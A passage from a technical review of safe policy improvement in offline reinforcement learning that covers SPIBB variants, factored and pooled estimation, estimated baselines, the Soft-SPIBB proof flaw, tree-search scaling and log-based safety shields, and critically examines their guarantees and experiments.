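|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 100 | 55 | 27 |
| Wet Chicken | 60 | 34 | 10 |
| Resource Gathering | 600 | 43 | 12 |

The thresholds fall most on Resource Gathering because it has the most states, so removing 2^|S| makes the most difference there.

Wienhöft and colleagues repeated the experiment 1,000 times for each dataset size. The lower thresholds led to improvement with less data on all three problems. On Gridworld, the beta-based version began to beat the baseline with about half as much data as standard SPIBB. In these experiments, lowering the threshold per state-action pair reduced the size of the whole dataset needed by roughly the same factor, though this isn't guaranteed in general. Basic RL had CVaR values well below the baseline at several dataset sizes in every problem.

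These results provide little evidence about the new theorems. With V = 1, the three Gridworld thresholds in the table share an error term of about 56, so the guarantee they share is empty. The experiments compare SPIBB with itself at higher and lower thresholds, and a user could have picked the lower ones without any theorem.

### When the structure is known

The methods so far treat every state-action pair as a separate estimation problem. Knowing the environment's structure can reduce the data needed, because one observation may then be informative about many pairs.

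Simão worked on this idea at Delft before he joined Jansen's group. Simão and Spaan (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping in Factored Environments*, consider states made up of several features, where each feature's next value depends on only some of the others. In their example, a heating system serves three rooms, and the first room shares a wall only with the second. Once the current temperatures of the first two rooms are known, the first room's next temperature does not depend on the third room's current one. The method can therefore predict it from all records in which the first two rooms had those temperatures, regardless of the third room's temperature.

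The algorithm estimates each feature separately and multiplies the probabilities to get the next state. It copies the baseline for a state-action pair if any of the estimates that the pair depends on has too few samples. The number of samples required for feature i is

m_i = (2|X|²/ε²) · log(|Q|·2^|Dom(X_i)|/δ).

Here ε is the permitted L1 error in the transition probabilities, |X| is the number of features, |Q| is the number of separate distributions to estimate and |Dom(X_i)| is the number of values feature i can take. With ten temperature levels per room, there are 1,000 states, but the exponent is only 10. The errors of the features add up, so each must be smaller, which introduces the factor |X|², here 9.

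Simão and Spaan tested the method on Taxi, a standard problem with 500 states in which a taxi must pick up a passenger and drive to a destination. The baseline had a mean return of −25.9. With 50 trajectories, standard SPIBB reached −24.4 and the factored version reached −5.9. With 20 trajectories, the factored version was already better than the baseline. For each method, they used the lowest thresholds that stayed safe, and finding these requires a simulator.

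Their other test problem was a network of eight computers. In one experiment, the baseline always chose the second-best action. Standard SPIBB cannot improve a deterministic baseline, but the factored methods improved this one by using samples of the other actions from states that shared the relevant features.

All this assumes that the user knows which features affect which. In *Structure Learning for Safe Policy Improvement* (2019), Simão and Spaan combined the algorithm with methods that learn these dependencies from the data. Where the features were largely independent, the combined algorithm needed nearly as few samples as the version given the structure in advance.

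### Pooling samples and removing hopeless actions

Engelen and colleagues, a team that includes Suilen but neither Jansen nor Simão, instead assume that the user knows which actions share the same probabilities, but not what those probabilities are. For example, a move on a slippery grid might go in the chosen direction with an unknown probability p and in each of the other three with probability (1 − p)/3. If p is the same everywhere, a move recorded in one cell helps to estimate p in every cell.

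The user describes the environment as a parametric MDP, which labels each transition with an expression such as p or (1 − p)/3. The algorithm pools the samples of all state-action pairs whose transitions have the same set of labels. Pairs that share only some labels stay separate. The algorithm uses the pooled frequencies in the estimated MDP and compares the pooled count with N∧. The SPIBB proof still applies because pooling only combines repeated runs of the same random experiment.

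Their second technique removes actions that an optimal policy would never take. It needs no data, only the rewards and the list of possible transitions. For each state, the algorithm computes the return that the agent can secure even if every step has the worst possible outcome. It then computes what each action could yield if every later step had the best possible outcome. In one example, the agent can secure at least 0, while one action yields about −182 at best. The algorithm deletes that action because no transition probabilities could make it worthwhile.

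Comparing extremes misses some cases. If one action earns a prize with probability p and another earns the same prize with probability p², the first is better for every p strictly between 0 and 1, yet either might succeed or fail, so their best and worst outcomes are the same. Engelen and colleagues therefore also tried satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, programs that check whether a set of equations and inequalities has any solution. Here, a solution would be a set of parameter values that makes an action optimal. On the 25-state Gridworld, one solver took six hours to establish that a single state-action pair could not be removed, and another had produced no answer after twelve. Engelen and colleagues concluded that the technique is not currently practical, though a better encoding might help.

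They tested the other two techniques on five problems, with 1,024 repetitions and a threshold of 200. Pooling reduced the data needed by more than two orders of magnitude on Gridworld and on a 20-round game of rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent. Removing actions reduced it by about two orders of magnitude on Taxi and Pac-Man but had no effect on the other three problems. Taxi was the only problem where both techniques applied, and combining them worked best there.

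Pooling also made the worst runs worse. On Taxi, Resource Gathering and rock-paper-scissors, the 10%-CVaR or 1%-CVaR sometimes fell below the baseline, and it fell further with pooling than with standard SPIBB. An unlucky pooled estimate spoils decisions everywhere the shared probability matters, rather than in one place as an unpooled estimate normally would. Pooling therefore does not match standard SPIBB on every dataset, although Engelen and colleagues write that it is guaranteed to do at least as well. Their claim can still be true of the bound. Raising the threshold to 1,000 in rock-paper-scissors suppressed the problem and kept most of the savings.

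They also point out that every observed loss stayed within the admissible loss ζ. But ζ was about 2,895 on Taxi, and in rock-paper-scissors it was about 41 at the lower threshold and 19 at the higher one. With probability 0.4, the rock-paper-scissors opponent plays the move that would have beaten the player's previous one, and it plays each of the other two moves with probability 0.3. The best reply gains 0.1 points per round on average and the worst loses 0.1, so over 20 rounds two policies can differ by at most about 4 points, which is well below both values of ζ.

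## Unknown baselines, unsafe baselines and large state spaces

SPIBB copies the baseline's action probabilities wherever data are scarce, so the user has to know those probabilities. Logs of human decisions often don't include them. A hospital's records, for example, show which treatment a patient received, but not how likely the doctors were to choose a different one. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, estimate the probabilities from the logs. If the logs contain N(s) visits to state s, and the baseline took action a on N(s, a) of them, the estimate is N(s, a)/N(s). In states that never occur in the logs, every action gets the same probability. SPIBB then runs with the estimate in place of the baseline.

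The estimate of the baseline is least reliable where data are scarce, which is also where SPIBB depends on it most. Suppose the baseline takes a harmful action 10 per cent of the time in some state, but the logs contain only four visits to that state, with the harmful action taken on two of them. The estimated probability is then 50 per cent. Two samples of the action are too few for SPIBB to depart from that estimate, so the new policy takes the harmful action five times as often as the baseline.

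The guarantee therefore needs a larger admissible loss. If a method has loss ζ with a known baseline, its loss with an estimated one is

ζ + (2R_max/(1−γ)) · √( (3|S||A| + 4·log(1/δ′)) / (2n) ),

where n is the number of trajectories. The permitted failure probability also rises, from δ to δ + 2δ′.

The proof splits the new policy's shortfall from the true baseline into two parts. The ordinary SPI guarantee limits how far the new policy can fall below the estimated baseline, and the added term limits how far the estimated baseline can fall below the true one. A policy's return depends only on the rewards and on how often it visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted, so the proof compares both baselines' visits with those in the logs. The proof is informal in two steps. It treats the estimated baseline as if it had produced the data, on the grounds that it fits the data better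 than the true one does, and it assumes that fitting the estimate to the logs can only bring its visits closer to the logged ones.

The added term depends on the number of trajectories rather than samples, because the steps within a trajectory are not independent. Raising N∧ does not reduce this term. Simão and colleagues point out that if it did, a user could take an empty dataset, pretend that an optimal policy had produced it and expect a safe improvement on that policy.

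Their random test problems have 50 states, 4 actions and returns between 0 and 1, with up to 2,000 trajectories. With γ = 0.95 and δ′ = 0.05, the added loss at 2,000 trajectories is about 16, and reducing it to 1 would take about 490,000 trajectories. In practice, using the estimate did little harm on these problems. Over 250,000 runs with near-optimal baselines, SPIBB did slightly better on average with the estimated baseline than with the true one. Its bad runs were worse with the estimate when there were few trajectories, but the difference had mostly disappeared by about 100 trajectories.

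Estimating the baseline reduced performance more on the simulated helicopter from the original SPIBB experiments, where one of the estimates came from a neural network trained to predict the logged actions. The true baseline had a mean return of 2.27.

| Recorded steps | Baseline used by SPIBB | Mean return | Runs that beat the true baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | True | 2.85 | 93% |
| 3,000 | Estimated | 2.29 | 58% |
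| 10,000 | True | 3.34 | 99% |
| 10,000 | Estimated | 2.97 | 97% |

With 3,000 steps, using the estimate meant that about four runs in ten failed to improve on the baseline.

### The flaw in Soft-SPIBB

The most reliable helicopter results came from Soft-SPIBB, a variant from Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*. With the network's estimate of the baseline, it beat the true baseline in 76 per cent of runs at 3,000 steps and in 99.6 per cent at 10,000. Where SPIBB either fixes an action's probability or frees it completely, Soft-SPIBB gives each state a budget ε for changes:

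Σ_a e(s, a) · |π_new(a | s) − π_b(a | s)| ≤ ε.

Here e(s, a) is an error bound that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N(s, a). If two actions have error bounds of 0.2 and 0.8, moving probability m from one to the other uses m × (0.2 + 0.8) = m of the budget, so a budget of 0.3 allows a shift of at most 0.3.

The safety proof assumes that data do not become scarce too quickly along a trajectory. On average, the error at the next state-action pair must be less than 1/γ times the error at the current one, which allows an increase of up to about 5 per cent at γ = 0.95. Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches on Discrete Markov Decision Processes*, showed that this assumption fails in very simple cases. Suppose an action leads to one of two final states with equal probability, and no other action leads to either. A hundred samples of the action then give about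 50 visits to each final state, where the error is √2 ≈ 1.41 times as large. On randomly generated MDPs, they found no baseline and dataset that satisfied the assumption for any discount factor above 0.6.

Nadjahi and colleagues also gave a theorem without this assumption, but it applies only if the new policy favours better-than-baseline actions in every state. Soft-SPIBB does not enforce this condition, so it has no valid safety proof.

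Scholl and colleagues list the 2020 paper on estimated baselines among those that repeat the mistaken claim, and it does claim to prove bounds for both SPIBB and Soft-SPIBB. But its theorem applies only to methods that already have an SPI guarantee, which it loosens to account for error in estimating the baseline. The flaw therefore removes only the bound for Soft-SPIBB. The theorem, its application to SPIBB and the experimental results still hold, although neither this theorem nor SPIBB's own covers the helicopter experiments.

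Scholl and colleagues repaired the method by adding the missing requirement. The repaired method compares actions by the average returns that followed them in the logs, and the proof treats those returns as independent. It performed almost as well as the original.

### Planning only for the states that come up

SPIBB recalculates the policy for every state in each round, so its running time grows with at least the square of the number of states. *Scalable Safe Policy Improvement via Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2023), by Castellini, Bianchi and colleagues, including Simão, introduces MCTS-SPIBB, which computes the policy while the agent is running, and only for its current state. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures and concentrates on actions that have gone well so far.

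The simulations run in the estimated MDP and follow SPIBB's rule. In each simulated state, the algorithm picks each uncertain action with the probability the baseline gives it. Otherwise, it picks the well-sampled action with the highest average return plus a bonus for actions the search has rarely tried. When the search ends, SPIBB's usual update for the current state uses these averages as the estimated values. The agent then acts, and a new search begins from the next state.

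Castellini and colleagues prove that the result converges to SPIBB's policy as the number of simulations grows, so SPIBB's guarantee holds only in the limit. With finitely many simulations, their error bound contains a factor that grows exponentially with search depth. For two uncertain and two well-sampled actions per state and a depth of 20, this factor is about a trillion, so the bound is useless for a few thousand simulations.

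One of their tests, SysAdmin, has an agent look after a ring of computers that sometimes fail. Each computer is either working or not, so a network of n computers has 2^n states. On a laptop, the faster version of SPIBB could handle 12 computers (4,096 states). MCTS-SPIBB improved on the baseline with 35 computers, or about 34 billion states. With 4,000 simulations, each decision took about 12 seconds. Tree search reduces the computation needed, but it doesn't make up for a shortage of data. The logs contained 5,000 trajectories whatever the size of the network, and the share of actions with enough samples fell from 98 per cent with 4 computers to 4 per cent with 35.

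*Scalable Safe Policy Improvement for Factored Multi-Agent MDPs* (Bianchi, Zorzi and colleagues, 2024), which Simão also co-authored, extended the method to teams of agents under central control. Thirty-two agents with two actions each have about 4 billion joint actions, too many to try one by one. The algorithm treats the value of a joint action as a sum of terms for single agents and for pairs of agents that affect each other. It also counts samples separately for each part of the system, as Simão and Spaan did for factored problems.

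It improved on the baseline in a 32-computer network with about 10^30 states. In a delivery problem with 16 drones, about 10^41 states and 10^16 joint actions, it raised the mean return from 454 to 748. The proof does not fully cover these cases. In the largest problems, the method for picking joint actions is certain to find the best one only if the links between agents form no loops, and the drones' links can form several. An exact alternative was already too slow with 16 computers. The proof also assumes that the search bonus can be split among the agents, which Bianchi and colleagues call an open problem.

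In *Scaling Safe Policy Improvement* (2025), Bianchi, Castellini and colleagues, again including Simão, tested MCTS-SPIBB and a new method, SDP-SPIBB, on four benchmark problems. SDP-SPIBB keeps SPIBB's usual calculation but restricts it to state-action pairs with enough data, so the amount of computation depends on the size of the dataset instead of the number of states. In *Scalable Safe Policy Improvement for Single and Multi-Agent Systems*, Bianchi, Castellini and Farinelli report that both methods improved on the baseline in a version of SysAdmin with 16 computers and nine conditions per computer, which has about 2 × 10^15 states. Both failed with 24 computers because there were too many joint actions.

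Delgrange and colleagues handle continuous and high-dimensional states with a mainly online method that relies on a learned world model, a network that predicts what happens next.

### Building a shield from the logs

These methods all fall back on the baseline, so if the baseline is dangerous in a poorly sampled state, the new policy will be too. Jansen had earlier worked on shields for agents that learn by trial and error, which remove actions whose estimated risk of violating a safety requirement is too high. Computing a shield normally requires a model of all safety-relevant parts of the environment. Galesloot and colleagues, including Jansen, compute a shield from the logs instead. The user must specify which states are unsafe, which are targets and which transitions are possible, but not how likely the transitions are.

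1. Estimate the probability of each transition and put an interval around it.
2. For each state and action, find the worst-case probability of reaching a target before an unsafe state.
3. Remove every action whose worst-case risk of failing to do so is θ or more.
4. Divide the baseline probability of the removed actions equally among the remaining actions in that state.
5. Run SPIBB on the remaining actions, with this shielded baseline as the fallback.

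The intervals come from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an observed frequency can stray from the true probability. After N samples, the error exceeds

η = √( log(2/δ_T) / (2N) )

with probability at most δ_T. Dividing the total failure probability δ equally among all transitions gives δ_T. The result is an interval MDP, which has a range for each transition probability instead of a single number. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the true values lie within their ranges.

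The Random MDPs test problem has 50 states, 4 actions and 4 possible next states for each action, which makes 800 transitions. With δ = 0.1, δ_T is 0.000125, and 100 samples give an interval of about ±0.22. At 3 samples, the N∧ used in three of the four test problems, the interval is ±1.27, which covers every probability from 0 to 1. Galesloot and colleagues say they chose Hoeffding's inequality for its simplicity and that other statistical methods may give tighter intervals.

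The implementation also departs slightly from the inequality, which applies to plain frequencies, because Galesloot and colleagues centre their intervals on smoothed estimates. On Random MDPs, the smoothing amounts to adding four imaginary samples of each outcome, so an outcome that occurred 90 times in 100 gets an estimate of 94/116 ≈ 0.81 instead of 0.9. The stated confidence does not strictly hold for these shifted intervals, although the shift shrinks with more data.

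To find the worst case, the algorithm gives targets a value of 1 and unsafe states a value of 0. For all other states it repeats the calculation

Q(s, a) = min_P Σ_s′ P(s′) · V(s′), V(s) = max_a Q(s, a),

where P ranges over all the distributions that the intervals allow. Suppose an action has led to a target 90 times and to an unsafe state 10 times. With an interval of ±0.22 and no smoothing, its worst-case risk is 0.32. At θ = 0.2, the shield removes it, although its estimated risk is only 0.1. At the same frequencies, the action would need about 485 samples to pass.

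If the baseline gives three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the shield removes the third action, the shielded baseline gives them 0.6, 0.4 and 0. SPIBB then keeps these new probabilities for any action with too few samples, so it may fix such an action at a higher probability than the original baseline did.

### What the shield guarantees

With probability at least 1 − δ, every action that passes the test is "θ-safe" in the true MDP. An action is θ-safe if, after taking it, the agent can still reach a target before an unsafe state with probability at least 1 − θ. But this second probability is calculated for an agent that takes the safest available actions from then on, and the new policy might not do so.

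The parameter θ limits the risk of each decision but not the risk of a whole run, because Galesloot and colleagues ignore past risk to keep the problem tractable. Suppose one action in a state leads straight to a target. Another is more profitable, but it leads to an unsafe state 10 per cent of the time and otherwise back to the same state. With θ = 0.2 and enough data, the shield allows the profitable action every time, because the agent could always take the safe one next. An agent that takes the profitable action ten times has only a 35 per cent chance of avoiding the unsafe state, and one that never stops is certain to end up there.

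The theorem also assumes that every state has at least one θ-safe action. If a state has none, the algorithm keeps the action with the lowest worst-case risk and any others close to it, but the theorem does not cover this case. Such states are probably common in small datasets. When the intervals rule out nothing, the worst case puts nearly all the probability on the worst possible next state, so one dangerous outcome is enough to disqualify an action, however unlikely that outcome really is.

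The new policy is meant to outperform the shielded baseline, which may have a lower return than the original baseline if the shield removes a risky but high-reward action. Galesloot and colleagues give no separate loss formula for this comparison. The original SPIBB proof does not apply directly, because it assumes that the fallback policy produced the logs, but here the unshielded baseline produced them.

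### Experiments with the shield

Galesloot and colleagues used four test problems. They added five traps to Random MDPs. In Wet Chicken, the unsafe outcome is going over the waterfall. Frozen Lake is a slippery eight-by-eight grid with holes. In Pacman, an agent crosses a seven-by-seven maze while avoiding two ghosts that move at random, which gives 49³, or about 118,000, states. The baselines mixed a sensible policy with random actions, and the algorithms had to estimate these baselines from the logs using the 2020 method. Each experiment had 1,000 runs, so the 1%-CVaR is the mean of the ten worst. Galesloot and colleagues also tested the shield with DUIPI, an older method that penalises actions with uncertain values.

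Shielding helped most when there was little data, and it generally helped the worst runs more than the average. On Pacman, the 1%-CVaR of the shielded methods was higher than the unshielded methods' average at every dataset size. With large datasets, shielded and unshielded methods tended to perform about equally well.

On Frozen Lake, the shielded methods almost never had a negative return. With small datasets, they learned to avoid the holes but never reached the goal, while the unshielded methods missed the goal and took unsafe actions. On Random MDPs, even the shielded policies' returns started slightly below zero, because so many actions risk ending in a trap.

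Galesloot and colleagues judged safety by the returns. Only unsafe states have negative rewards in these problems, so a policy with a negative return must sometimes reach one. A policy with a positive return may do so too, since other rewards can outweigh the penalty. The comparison also favours the shielded methods, which are given the unsafe states and the possible transitions in advance, while plain SPIBB is not. The baselines acted partly at random, so they took many risky actions that a shield could remove. Shielding would probably help less with a cautious human-designed baseline.

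Galesloot and colleagues acknowledge that a shield based on worst cases can be too cautious and block high-reward, low-risk actions. As data accumulate, the shield can instead become too permissive. On Random MDPs, an action with an estimated risk of 0.15 has a worst-case risk of about 0.37 after 100 samples, so the shield blocks it at θ = 0.2. After about 2,000 samples, the interval is only ±0.05, and the shield begins to allow the action. In some test problems, the shielded baseline therefore got worse with more data. They had chosen values of θ that worked well for small datasets and kept them fixed throughout.
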